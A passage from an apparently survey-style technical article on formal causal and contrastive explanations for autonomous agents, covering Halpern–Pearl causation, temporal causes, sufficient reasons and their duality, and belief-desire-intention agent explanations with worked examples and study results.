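- "You had no certificate and there was no freeze" fails condition 3, because the missing certificate meets condition 2 by itself.
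- "There was a freeze" meets all four conditions, but on trace A it is false.

The basic definition does not require explanations to be true. Halpern and Pearl point out that one can add this requirement, but then her rejection has no explanation. This is odd, since she would want to hear that there was no freeze and that a certificate would have got her an offer.

Halpern and Pearl also allow other notions of cause in their definition, and using one helps here. Under the 2015 dependence condition, the missing certificate alone is no longer a cause in context C, so it no longer meets condition 2. "You had no certificate and there was no freeze" now passes all four conditions, and it is true. On trace C, "you had no certificate and there was a freeze" passes in the same way. Whether a rejected applicant can get a useful answer therefore depends on which definition of cause is used, even though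 the two definitions agree about Suzy and Billy.

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Sander Beckers, 2022) separates sufficiency from dependence. A *sufficient explanation* gives values that would guarantee the outcome if someone brought them about, and a *counterfactual explanation* gives a change that would have led to a different outcome. Beckers defines actual causation in terms of these explanations, whereas Halpern and Pearl define explanation in terms of causation. Beckers wants explanations to guide action. An employer who wants to be sure of making no offers can use the fact that a hiring freeze guarantees rejection, while an applicant needs to know what she could change.

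Few everyday explanations meet condition 2 in every context, so Halpern and Pearl also define *partial explanations*. Suppose Victoria is tanned, and we hear that she went to the Canary Islands. The trip may not have caused the tan, because it might have been cloudy there and she might have gone to a tanning salon. If the probability of sun, given the tan and the trip, is 0.9, the trip is a partial explanation with a "goodness" of 0.9. Goodness alone is a poor guide to what to tell people, because "there was oxygen" is a very good partial explanation of a forest fire for someone who thinks there is a slight chance that another gas fed it. Halpern and Pearl therefore separately measure *explanatory power*, which is how likely the explanation was to cause the event, judged before anyone knew that the event had happened. Oxygen has very low explanatory power for the fire. They found no obvious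 way to weigh goodness and explanatory power against the probability that the explanation is true.

### Agents that run without end

Structural models of this kind have finitely many variables, so they cover a run only up to some fixed length. Many autonomous agents have no natural last step. One example is an *arbiter*, a program that grants a shared resource to one client at a time. Suppose one client requests access at every step forever, and the arbiter keeps granting it. It is hard to say which request caused this repeated access, because the client would still get access infinitely often if we deleted any one request, or the first million.

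A cause can be a pattern over time, such as a client repeatedly sending requests, rather than a single event. In *Synthesis of Temporal Causality*, Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues (2024) point out that highlighting events in a log does not show whether two events were each enough to cause the effect or only caused it together, or whether a repeated event mattered once or infinitely often. Norine Coenen and colleagues had addressed this problem in 2022 by proposing that a cause can be a temporal property, such as "always eventually request" (□◇ *request*). Their three conditions resemble Halpern and Pearl's. The actual trace must satisfy both the cause and the effect, the effect must be absent on the closest traces without the cause, and no stricter property may meet these first two conditions.

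The second condition causes trouble when there are no closest traces, as with the server that could always have stopped signalling a little later. The condition is then true for the empty reason that there is nothing to check. Coenen and colleagues avoided this by restricting how similarity may be measured. Finkbeiner and colleagues changed the condition instead. For every trace without the cause, there must be one at least as close to the actual trace that has neither the cause nor the effect. They proved that a cause in this sense is unique if it exists, and that it can be written in one line. For an actual trace π, an effect E and a system T, the cause is:

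$$\{\rho \mid \text{every trace } \sigma \text{ of } T \text{ with } \sigma \le_\pi \rho \text{ satisfies } E\}$$

Here ρ is a sequence of inputs or actions, and $\sigma \le_\pi \rho$ means that σ is at least as close to π as ρ is. With the usual measure of closeness, used in the hiring example, a sequence belongs to the cause if the effect still occurs when all of the sequence's changes to π are made, and when any subset of them is made. The cause is thus the largest *downward closed* set of sequences that produce the effect, meaning that whenever it contains a sequence, it also contains every sequence closer to the actual run.

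In their work on explainability requirements, Finkbeiner and colleagues apply this definition to a Dutch auction, in which the price drops at every step and the first bidder wins. The auction is open for three steps. Bidder 1 bids at the first and third steps, nobody else bids, and at the fourth step the system announces that she has won. To find the cause of her win, hold everyone else's actions fixed and vary hers:

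| Her bids | Does she win? | In the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (actual) | yes | yes |
| 1 only | yes | yes |
| 3 only | yes | yes |
| 1, 2 and 3 | yes | yes |
| 1 and 2 | yes | yes |
| 2 and 3 | yes | yes |
| 2 only | yes | no |
| none | no | no |

The cause of her win is "she bid at the first or the third step". Bidding only at the second step would also have won, but it is not in the cause because it requires changing the actual run by dropping both of her bids and adding a new one. If she only drops the two bids, she loses. The definition therefore describes what made her win on this run, not every way of winning. It does not address whether she can know this cause from what she observes.

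The third-step bid has the same role as Billy's rock. She had already won with her first bid, and the third would have won only if she had not made the first. "The first or the third" is a good answer if she asks what she would have had to change to lose, but a poor one if she asks which bid won. The full definition by Coenen and colleagues can handle some such cases through contingencies, which partly reset a system's outputs and state to their actual values, much as the 2015 definition holds BH at 0. The tool by Finkbeiner and colleagues lets users switch contingencies on or off. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (2023) found a minor divergence between the definition by Coenen and colleagues and Halpern's, even with contingencies.

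### How large can a temporal cause get?

A tool represents a temporal cause as an automaton, a finite graph that accepts exactly the sequences in the cause. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) studies how large this automaton has to be and whether a simple effect always has a simple cause. The answers depend on the type of effect. In the table, n is the number of states of the system, and the last column shows how fast the cause automaton must grow in the worst case, up to constant factors.

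| Type of effect | Example | Is the cause always of the same type? | Growth with n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | the robot never enters the ward | yes | $2^n$ |
| Guarantee | the robot eventually arrives | yes | $2^n$ |
| Recurrence | the robot recharges again and again | yes | $3^n$ |
| Persistence | from some point on, the robot stays docked | no | $2^{\Omega(n \log n)}$ |

For a system with only 20 states, $2^n$ is about a million and $3^n$ about 3.5 billion. The dependence on the effect is worse, since the automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the effect's description, even for safety and guarantee effects. Carelli and colleagues regard system size as more important in practice because systems tend to be much larger than the effects people ask about. Their upper and lower bounds match for system size.

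The third column matters for monitoring because, if a safety effect has a safety cause, any departure from the cause shows up after finitely many steps. Carelli and colleagues show that this advantage can be lost when an effect combines safety and guarantee properties. Suppose a robot sends a signal at every step, and the effect is that it either never falls silent or at some point signals again after a silence. The cause is that it signals infinitely often. A run that eventually goes silent for good is excluded from the cause, even if it resumed signaling earlier, because a run closer to the actual one signals without a break until that same point and then stops, so it lacks the effect. A monitor can therefore confirm the effect as soon as it sees a resumed signal, but it can't confirm the cause from any finite log.

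These are worst cases, and the prototype by Finkbeiner and colleagues often did much better. One of their test systems was a circuit that a neural network had designed incorrectly. The tool traced its failure to four input values in the first three steps, and an engineer can use this result because changing any one of them would have avoided the failure. The results for arbiters were less encouraging. For an arbiter with four clients and 46 states, the tool took 33 seconds to find the cause of repeated grants, and it returned an automaton with 214 states. This cause is correct, but in this form it is not yet an explanation that a person could use. The automaton means only that the client requests access again and again, and the researchers had to work out the short formula for this by hand.

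### Do the verdicts depend too much on the modeller?

In an example Halpern takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives as it would have anyway. Did flipping the switch cause the arrival?

If one variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause of the train's arrival under any version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. If the model instead has a variable for each track that records whether it is blocked, the flip is a cause under the 2005 version but not under the 2015 version. If it has one variable for "the train went left" and another for "the train went right", the flip is a cause under both, because we can hold "the train did not go left" at its actual value and undo the flip, which leaves the train on neither track, so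 it never arrives. A programmer who decides whether a driverless car's log should have one field for the route or a separate field for each road can likewise change what counts as a cause, but is unlikely to think of that decision as a causal claim.

Halpern considers this sensitivity partly a virtue, because the variables in a model show which differences we care about. For the train, he and Christopher Hitchcock also propose ignoring scenarios that are less normal than what actually happened, such as a train on neither track. This works, but someone has to rank the scenarios by how normal they are, and two parties to an accident investigation may disagree about the ranking as much as they did about the cause. Halpern and Pearl also note that adding a variable can create an explanation where there was none. If a television has no picture "for inexplicable reasons", and we represent those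 reasons with a variable, then that variable can explain the blank screen. A robot that reports "unclassified fault" may satisfy the definition in the same way.

Temporal causes leave less room for this, since they can use the system model that engineers already need for verification, although getting such a model is itself a problem for an agent with a learned policy. But they also require choosing a similarity relation. In the auction, suppose we call one run closer than another if it changes *fewer* steps, whichever steps those are. Bidding at steps 1 and 2 changes two steps. Never bidding also changes two steps, and it loses. Bidding at steps 1 and 2 is therefore excluded from the cause, even though she keeps the bid that actually won. The cause becomes "her actual bids, with at most one change", which is a much worse explanation than "the first or the third". This is a good reason to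 prefer the usual measure here, but it depends on our judgement of the example, since either measure is mathematically valid.

Researchers also disagree about how to define a cause. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) cites criticisms that the Halpern–Pearl approach fails on some examples and isn't expressive enough, and lists several rivals, some of which don't use counterfactuals. In one account that the paper builds on, the direct cause is the action that made the effect true for good, and the indirect causes are the earlier actions that made that action possible. Suppose a power plant's cooling system fails, a technician repairs it, and it fails again. The second failure is the direct cause of the system being down, and the repair is an indirect cause, because a system that is already down can't fail. Including the repair is defensible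 as a history of the event, but few technicians would accept it as a cause in an incident report. The account also can't identify a cause when a reactor overheats some time after a pipe bursts, because no action happens at the moment the temperature crosses the limit. Khan and colleagues proposed two new definitions for such continuous changes, one of them based on a modified but-for test, and proved them equivalent.

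Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that a definition of actual cause is the right one, and says that one can show at most that it is useful. This is less of a problem for engineers if a causal explanation comes with its variables, its version of the definition and, for temporal causes, its similarity relation, because someone who rejects the verdict can then say which of these they would change. An engineer could also use only single facts that pass the but-for test, on which all versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition agree once the model is fixed. But designers give a machine two brakes or three sensors so that many outcomes will not depend on any single component.

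## When is it enough to name conditions that guarantee or reverse the outcome?

When two sensors can each stop a robot arm and both fire, neither signal passes the but-for test. Either signal alone would have been enough, and the arm would have kept moving only if both sensors had stayed silent. A *sufficient reason* is a set of facts that guarantees the outcome whatever else varies, such as the signal from the left sensor. A *contrastive explanation* is a change that would have led to a different outcome, such as silencing both sensors. Both definitions treat the system as a function from inputs to an outcome, so they don't require a model of the steps in between. For the same reason, they can't be used to determine which signal actually stopped the motor.

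### Two definitions and a three-input example

Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, state both definitions for a function f with inputs x = (x₁, …, xₙ). A set R of input positions is a sufficient reason for f(x) if fixing those inputs fixes the outcome:

$$\text{for every } y:\quad \big(y_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in R\big) \;\Rightarrow\; f(y) = f(x)$$

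The set of all inputs is always a sufficient reason but explains very little, so people usually want a *minimal* sufficient reason, one that stops being sufficient if we drop anything from it. Many papers, including *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), call sufficient reasons "abductive explanations". A contrastive explanation is an alternative input y, as close as possible to the original input x, with a different outcome. We can also describe it by the positions where y differs from x, which makes it easier to compare with a sufficient reason.

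The three-input example by Barceló and colleagues could describe a robot arm that moves only if a safety gate is closed (input 3) and at least one of two operators is pressing a button (inputs 1 and 2). The gate is currently open, nobody is pressing a button, and the arm is still.

| | Minimal sets of inputs | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reasons | {1, 2} | neither operator pressed a button |
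| | {3} | the gate was open |
| Contrastive explanations | {1, 3} | operator 1 presses and the gate is closed |
| | {2, 3} | operator 2 presses and the gate is closed |

Each sufficient reason in the table must share an input with each contrastive explanation. If they had no input in common, we could make the contrastive change while keeping every fact in the sufficient reason, and the outcome would have to both change and stay the same. Conversely, any set of inputs that overlaps with every minimal contrastive explanation guarantees the outcome. If it did not, changing some of the remaining inputs would alter the outcome, and those changed inputs would contain a minimal contrastive explanation that does not overlap with the set.

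The minimal sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the *minimal hitting sets* of the minimal contrastive explanations, meaning the sets that share an element with each of them and contain nothing superfluous, and vice versa. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this duality in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, using a result from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of fault diagnosis. A program with a complete list of one kind can thus compute the other. For neural networks, *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that computing the contrastive explanations first is often faster than searching for the smallest sufficient reason directly. It also follows from the duality that an input belongs to some minimal sufficient reason if and only if it belongs to some minimal contrastive explanation, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine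 Learning* (2022) records.

The duality holds only if every other outcome counts as a reversal. Suppose a hiring program makes an offer to applicants with both a certificate and experience, puts those with only one on a waiting list, and rejects the rest. A rejected applicant asks why she did not get an offer. She would have needed both, so the only contrastive explanation changes both facts. Its minimal hitting sets are "no certificate" and "no experience", but neither guarantees rejection. If she had experience but no certificate, for example, she would have been on the waiting list.

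In the original toy program, which only accepts or rejects, the applicant on trace C had no certificate and there was a hiring freeze. Each fact is a minimal sufficient reason for the rejection, and the only contrastive explanation changes both. The sufficient reasons here are the same as the causes under the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition, but this is not always so. Billy's throw, for example, is a sufficient reason for the broken bottle but not a cause.

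### Which of the reasons should the system give?

One outcome can have many minimal sufficient reasons, so one has to be chosen. Barceló and colleagues look for the smallest, which in the robot arm example is the open gate. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) uses a maze example to show that the smallest reason can be unhelpful. A path of 13 moves fails to reach the exit. The smallest sufficient reason is that the last move went right, because every 13-move path that ends this way fails. But move 11 occurs in five of the eight minimal reasons. It went up when only two moves remained, so someone fixing the route should probably start there.

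Cuartas Granada and colleagues therefore score each input by the share of minimal sufficient reasons that contain it. Move 11 scores 0.625 and the last move scores 0.125. They call this measure unbiased, but it loses information. For the robot arm, the open gate and the two unpressed buttons each score 0.5, although the gate was enough by itself and neither button was.

A designer also has to choose between explanations that name conditions guaranteeing the outcome and contrastive explanations, which name conditions that would reverse it. Ignatiev and colleagues computed both for predictions on six public data sets. The contrastive explanations tended to be shorter, averaging between 1.4 and 3.6 inputs depending on the data set, and they suggest users may prefer contrastive explanations for this reason. For behaviour over time, the evidence suggests the opposite.

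### Runs of fixed length

The definitions also apply to a run of fixed length if each fact at each step counts as a separate input. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026) extended them this way in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* and proved that the duality still holds. In their example, a delivery robot must eventually serve every request and must charge in the next step whenever its battery is low. In one two-step run, the robot receives a request at each step, has a low battery at the second, and neither delivers nor charges.

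This run has three minimal sufficient reasons for breaking the rules:

- The battery was low at the second step.
- There was a request at the second step and no delivery at that step.
- There was a request at the first step and no delivery at either step.

The smallest contrastive explanation has the robot deliver at the second step with a battery that is not low. Both kinds of answer can mislead an engineer here. A low battery at the second step guarantees a violation only because the run ends before the robot could charge, and a log one step longer might show it charging. The contrastive explanation changes the battery level as if the robot could choose it, because the definition allows any fact to vary independently of the others.

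Fionda and colleagues then tested their tool on 3,422 explanation problems from six real event logs, one of which covered hospital patients with sepsis. Where the tool found every explanation, the median sufficient reason had between 4 and 6 facts, depending on the log, while the median contrastive explanation had between 12 and 20. Contrastive explanations can be larger because a run can break many rules at once. Any one violation guarantees the verdict, but a contrastive explanation has to repair all of them. If a run contains ten separate violations and each has two possible repairs, there are ten sufficient reasons with two facts each and 1,024 contrastive explanations with ten changes each. With a limit of ten seconds of computing time, the tool could list all explanations for only about 30% of the problems. On average, it found a first sufficient reason in 0.09 seconds and a first contrastive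 explanation in about one second.

### The biased arbiter

Frenkel and Rutman Moshe extend both definitions to systems that run forever. They distinguish inputs, which the environment chooses, from outputs, and assume that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. A set R of input events, each tied to a particular step, is a sufficient reason for an effect φ if φ holds on every system trace that agrees with the actual trace on the events in R. This definition considers only traces that the system can produce, whereas Fionda and colleagues let every fact vary freely.

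The running example is a biased arbiter with two users. It grants every request from user 1, but it grants requests from user 2 only until user 1 makes a first request. Suppose both users request access at every step, and the arbiter grants it to user 1 each time.

The minimal sufficient reason why user 2 never gets access is a single event, user 1's request at the first step. Nothing that either user did later could have changed the outcome. A request by user 1 at the second step would not have been enough, because user 2 could have got access at the first. The contrastive explanation removes user 1's first request, so that user 2's request at that step succeeds. For a complaint from user 2, this is about as good an explanation as one could hope for, even though the trace contains infinitely many requests.

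If we instead ask why user 1 ever gets access, each of user 1's infinitely many requests is a minimal sufficient reason by itself. The only way to avoid the outcome is to remove them all. A single minimal reason can also be infinite. In one test system, it consists of a signal at every second step. A tool can still write it down because it repeats. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe prove that if the actual trace eventually repeats and a minimal set of events exists, then some minimal set also eventually repeats.

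### "Granted infinitely often"

Some effects have no minimal set of events that explains them. Suppose we ask why user 1 gets access infinitely often. A finite set of requests cannot guarantee this, because user 1 might make no more requests after the last of them. Any infinite set of user 1's requests does guarantee it, but removing one request leaves a set that is still infinite and still sufficient, so no sufficient reason is minimal. There is no minimal contrastive explanation either, because user 1, like the server that signals forever, could always have stopped later and still reversed the outcome.

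Frenkel and Rutman Moshe conclude that the duality fails for systems of this kind, though they prove half of it: every minimal contrastive explanation overlaps with every minimal sufficient reason. The proof of the other half fails because it assumes that any change that alters the outcome contains a minimal one, which is always true on a finite run but false for "granted infinitely often". They attribute the failure instead to the system, which they regard as a second component alongside the formula for the effect. This is doubtful because the inputs determine the whole run, so the system and the formula together are just one function from input sequences to "true" or "false".

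To get a minimum back, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe allow a reason to be a property of the whole input sequence. A *temporal sufficient reason* is a property that the actual inputs have and that guarantees the effect on every trace of the system. "User 1 requests access at every step" is one for "granted infinitely often", and the weaker "user 1 requests access infinitely often" is another. A minimal set of events contains as few facts as possible, so a minimal temporal reason should likewise demand as little as possible, which means that it admits as many input sequences as possible. There is always exactly one:

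$$P_{\min} = \{\, \text{inputs of } \tau \;\mid\; \tau \text{ is a trace of the system and } \tau \models \varphi \,\}$$

A tool computes it in three steps:

1. It translates the effect into an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences on which the effect holds.
2. It intersects this automaton with the system, which leaves the system's runs that have the effect.
3. It deletes the outputs from these runs, which is called projecting onto the inputs.

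Deleting the outputs loses no relevant information, since the inputs determine them. No temporal sufficient reason can be weaker than the remaining condition on the inputs, because every other input sequence leads to a run without the effect. In the biased arbiter, the reason for "granted infinitely often" is "user 1 requests access infinitely often", as expected. The tool returns the reason as an automaton, which sometimes has no equivalent formula in ordinary temporal logic. For example, if a system ignores every second input, the reason may be that a signal was on at every even step, which this logic cannot express.

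### What does it cost to check or find a reason?

The table gives the bounds that Frenkel and Rutman Moshe prove. The exponential bounds are in the size of the formula for the effect.

| Task | Set of events | Temporal property | Contrastive trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that it qualifies | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time |
| Check that it is minimal | PSPACE-hard, at most doubly exponential | compare with the unique minimum | PSPACE-complete |
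| Find a minimal one | at most triply exponential | exponential | at most doubly exponential |

Checking a proposed sufficient reason is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem. Checking an ordinary temporal formula against a system is also PSPACE-complete, so by this measure checking a sufficient reason is no harder than checking a safety requirement. Fionda and colleagues showed that checking a sufficient reason is easier on runs of fixed length, where it is coNP-complete, about as hard as proving that no assignment of truth values makes a logical formula true.

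The paper's introduction describes all of the verification problems as PSPACE-complete, but for minimal sets of events the paper proves only that the problem is PSPACE-hard. Its upper bound is much higher because the encoding compares the proposed set with every other sufficient reason. As Barceló and colleagues point out for functions, adding facts to a sufficient reason never makes it insufficient, so we can check whether a finite set is minimal by removing one fact at a time and testing whether the rest is still sufficient. This takes only one further PSPACE check per event, so the problem is PSPACE-complete for finite sets. The gap between the bounds in the table therefore matters only for infinite sets.

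Frenkel and Rutman Moshe also built a prototype, which they describe as preliminary, and ran it on a laptop. They hard-coded the system, trace and effect for each test.

| Task | Test cases | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Check a temporal reason | 11 | 0.38 to 0.98 seconds |
| Find the minimal temporal reason | 11 | 12 to 13 milliseconds |
| Find a minimal set of events | 11 | 1.03 to 7.01 seconds |
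| Find a minimal contrastive explanation | 4, one of which had none | 0.81 to 1.02 seconds |

Finite minimal sets had at most five events, and the automata for temporal reasons had at most four states. The run times show that the triply exponential bound does not rule out useful results on small examples, but they give little evidence of how the method would scale to a real controller. On the same 11 cases, the tool by Finkbeiner and colleagues took 72 to 81 milliseconds to find temporal causes. That tool solves a different problem, so the comparison does not show which approach is better.

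Without minimality, a sufficient reason can consist entirely of facts that made no difference. In one test case, an arbiter grants access at some point on every run, whatever anyone requests, so the minimal set of events is empty. "User 1 eventually requests access" still passes the check for a temporal sufficient reason, because the effect holds whenever this condition does. CATS, an existing tool that checks temporal causes, rejects the same condition as a cause.

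### Does the minimal temporal reason explain the run?

The actual trace does not appear in the formula for $P_{\min}$. As Frenkel and Rutman Moshe note, the minimal temporal reason is therefore the same for every trace on which the effect holds.

The minimal temporal reason for "user 2 never gets access" is that user 2 made no request before user 1's first one. This reason is the same on the trace where both users request access at every step and on a run where user 2 never requests anything. An operator investigating these cases gets the same report for both, although user 1 shut user 2 out in the first and user 2 never asked in the second. The minimal set of events does distinguish them, because "user 1 made a request at the first step" cites something that happened on the actual trace and mattered there.

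Similarly, every rejected applicant in the toy hiring program would get the explanation "you had no certificate or there was a freeze". The applicant on trace A would still not know whether a certificate would have helped.

Finkbeiner and colleagues rejected properties of this kind when they defined temporal causes. In their example, an effect occurs if signal y is on at the first step or signal x is on at any step. On the actual trace, x is always on and y never is. The property "y at the first step, or x at some step" covers every run with the effect, but they call it too general because y played no part on this trace. Their definition gives "x at some step" as the cause. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe's definition instead makes the longer property the minimal temporal reason. Frenkel co-wrote both papers, and the later one presents the two notions as answers to different questions.

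A temporal cause is a temporal sufficient reason, because the actual trace satisfies it and every run that satisfies it has the effect. It is usually stronger than the minimal temporal sufficient reason because it excludes input sequences that produce the effect in ways unconnected with the actual run. In one of the prototype's test cases, the minimal temporal reason for an error was that a signal was on at the first or second step, whereas the tool for temporal causes returned only the first step. The minimal set of events also contained only the signal at the first step.

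Cuartas Granada and colleagues faced a similar problem with automata that accept or reject words. If any set of words that an automaton can recognize may serve as an explanation, the most general reason why a given automaton accepts a word is the set of all words it accepts. They avoid this by allowing only explanations that keep some letters of the actual word and let the others vary, which ties each explanation to that word.

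The minimal temporal reason is best understood as a description of when the system produces the effect. It helps an engineer who wants to reproduce the effect or state what the environment must do to prevent it. A minimal set of events, if one exists, is a better answer to a question about a particular run.

Sometimes neither a minimal set of events nor a minimal temporal reason explains the outcome well. Suppose we add a maintenance key to the arbiter, and turning it at the first step gives user 1 permanent access. On the actual trace, nobody turns the key, and user 1 requests and gets access at every step. There is still no minimal set of events for "granted infinitely often". The minimal temporal reason is now "someone turned the key at the first step, or user 1 requests access infinitely often", which includes a key that nobody turned. The temporal cause is still "user 1 requests access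 infinitely often", so an engineer would have to use it to explain this run.

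## Should an explanation cite the agent's own beliefs, goals and preferences?

People usually explain their actions by giving reasons, and programmers can build some autonomous agents to do the same. Someone asked why he drank bad coffee from the office kitchen will probably say that he had no money for the shop or was in a hurry, rather than list a minimal set of facts that guaranteed he would drink it.

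*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent's beliefs as its view of the world, which may be incomplete or wrong, its desires as the states it aims for, and its intentions as what it has decided to pursue. In most implementations, programmers write the plans in advance and the agent chooses among them. The psychological words are names for parts of a program, so a "belief" that the battery is low may just be an entry in a database.

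### The coffee example

The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people cite three types of reasons: desires, beliefs and *valuings*, which express a liking or dislike for an action or its outcome. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) added valuings to the BDI model as preferences between options. The paper represents the agent's program as a *goal tree*. Its leaves are actions, each with preconditions and effects. Every other node is a goal, which the agent achieves either by doing everything directly below it or by choosing one of the options directly below it.

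In their example, an agent wants coffee and has three options:

| Option | Available if | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen coffee | a staff card is available | get a card, go to the kitchen, get coffee |
| Office coffee | Ann is in her office | go to her office, get a pod, get coffee |
| Shop coffee | the agent has money | go to the shop, pay, get coffee |

"Get a card" is also a choice, between the agent's own card and a colleague's.

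Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, defines the explanation of an action X as a set of factors, each with a time tag t. A factor has one of three forms:

$$D{:}_t\,N \qquad B{:}_t\,C \qquad V{:}_t\,N_1 < N_2$$

They mean that the agent desired N, believed C, or preferred N₂ to N₁. An algorithm collects the factors from the tree and the run by these rules:

- **Desires.** Include the goals above X, except those that only offer a choice. "I wanted kitchen coffee" already implies "I wanted coffee".
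- **Beliefs that made X possible.** Include the preconditions of X and of earlier actions, and the conditions on X and on the goals above it. Leave out a precondition that an earlier step was bound to achieve, such as being at the shop after walking there.
- **Beliefs that ruled out alternatives.** At each choice above X, include the fact that an option's condition was false.
- **Valuings.** At each choice above X, rank the chosen option above every other option that was available.

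Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. It could have used a colleague's card and it had money, but Ann was out. We ask why it got its own card. The rules return six factors:

| Factor | Source |
|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | the goal above the action |
| It had its own card | precondition of the action |
| A staff card was available | condition on kitchen coffee |
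| Ann was not in her office | rules out office coffee |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | choice of card |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | choice of coffee |

The 2022 version has two more types of factor. One links an action to a later one, as in "I went to the kitchen in order to get coffee there". The other covers failures, so if the agent walks to Ann's office, finds she has just left and goes to the shop instead, the explanation mentions the failed attempt.

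Winikoff and colleagues showed 109 people the coffee scenario and asked them to rank five explanations. The two highest-ranked explanations combined valuings with beliefs or gave a specific comparison, such as "better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop". In another survey, about a software personal assistant, valuings correlated most strongly with a high ranking, and people did not prefer explanations with "in order to" links. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, also found evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short.

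### "Why X and not Y?"

Six factors may be more than someone asking about a staff card needs, since they may only want to know why the agent did not borrow a colleague's. Winikoff uses the rejected alternative, called the *foil*, to filter the full explanation. The filter removes goals and conditions that the foil shares with X, the action being explained, and choices the agent made before the paths to X and the foil diverged. It also removes the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that X was the first thing to surprise the person asking.

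The plan for kitchen coffee includes both ways of getting a card, so the answer to "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?" omits everything about kitchens, offices and shops. The two remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred using that one.

The filter doesn't always help. If we ask why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop, the paths diverge at the top of the tree, and the rules keep all six factors. The answer includes Ann's absence and the preference between cards, although neither has anything to do with the shop. If the question doesn't specify a foil, the method combines the answers for all valid foils, which in this case also gives all six factors.

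*Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari, 2026) answers such questions with events from the agent's log. In its example, a household robot orders beer online and its owner asks why it did not get one from the fridge. The method compares the conditions of the plan the robot followed with those of the most similar plan that would have fetched a beer. The second plan required beer in the fridge, so the method searches the log for the last event that made this condition false. That event is the robot deleting its belief that the fridge contained beer, which tells the owner both when and why the option disappeared. But the method compares only these two plans, so it can miss an earlier decision that mattered more.

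### Do these explanations help people?

Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees with at least 20 nodes each, and compared full and contrastive explanations for every action and valid foil. A contrastive explanation is a filtered version of the full one, so the comparison measured how much shorter it was. Once full explanations had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanations stopped increasing.

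In the human study, Winikoff analysed data from 104 of the 161 respondents, after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent trust ratings. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Each person received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, and at the end everyone compared the two kinds of explanation.

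| Measure | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
|---|---|
| Preference | contrastive in two scenarios, full in two, no significant difference in two |
| Rated quality and level of detail | no significant difference |
| Trust, on a five-point scale | higher for both systems |
| Self-rated understanding | higher in one scenario of six (p = 0.041) |
| Confidence that the system acted correctly | higher in two scenarios of six |

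With contrastive explanations, median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. With full explanations, the medians were 3.0 and 3.17, though the paper is inconsistent about which belongs to which system. The result for understanding is weak, since one p-value of 0.041 among six tests could easily occur by chance.

Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or complex.

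The scenarios where people preferred full explanations show how much the choice of foil matters. In one, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula and explains, "I did this because I have a spatula." This makes sense if the alternative was tossing the pancake in the air, but not if the reader wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment. The full explanation mentions that the first side was ready. In the other, a drone with a low battery flies towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation omits the low battery and says only that the drone flew there instead of charging because it was not at the station. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil themselves.

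In the drone trust result, some of the contrastive explanations' advantage may come from being correct rather than from being short. In two of the three drone scenarios, the drone is delivering supplies, but the full explanation says that its task is to guide a first responder. The contrastive versions omit this apparent mistake. The systems also behaved sensibly in all six scenarios, so the study can't show whether contrastive explanations would make people trust a faulty system less. A driving study by Daniel Omeiza and colleagues, which Winikoff cites, is more relevant to accident investigation. In that study, contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding, but did make them better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

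### Knowing why in the situation calculus

A goal tree can show that the agent believed Ann was out, but not how it came to believe this or who gave it the goal of getting coffee. *Knowing Why* (Khan and Lespérance, 2021) uses a logic in which events can cause knowledge and knowledge can contribute to later events.

The logic is the *situation calculus*, where a situation is the history of actions so far. Causes are direct or indirect, as in the power plant example. An earlier action is an indirect cause if it made the direct cause possible or effective. Khan and Lespérance turned this existing definition into a formula that can appear inside a knowledge operator. An agent therefore knows that an action was a cause if the action was a cause in every situation the agent considers possible.

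Suppose a robot holding block 1 takes five actions, after which the block is broken. Dropping a fragile block breaks it, and quenching a block (cooling it rapidly) makes it fragile. The robot does not know whether block 1 was fragile at the start.

| Time | Action | A cause if block 1 was not fragile? | A cause if it was? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | drop block 1 | yes | yes |
| 1 | quench block 1 | yes | no |
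| 2 | quench block 2 | no | no |
| 3 | pick up block 1 | yes | no |
| 4 | drop block 1 | yes | no |

The robot knows that the first drop was a cause and that quenching block 2 was not. It doesn't know whether the other three actions were causes. Although it knows the first drop was a cause, it doesn't know what the drop contributed. If the block was fragile, the drop broke it, but if not, the drop only emptied the gripper so that the robot could pick the block up again later.

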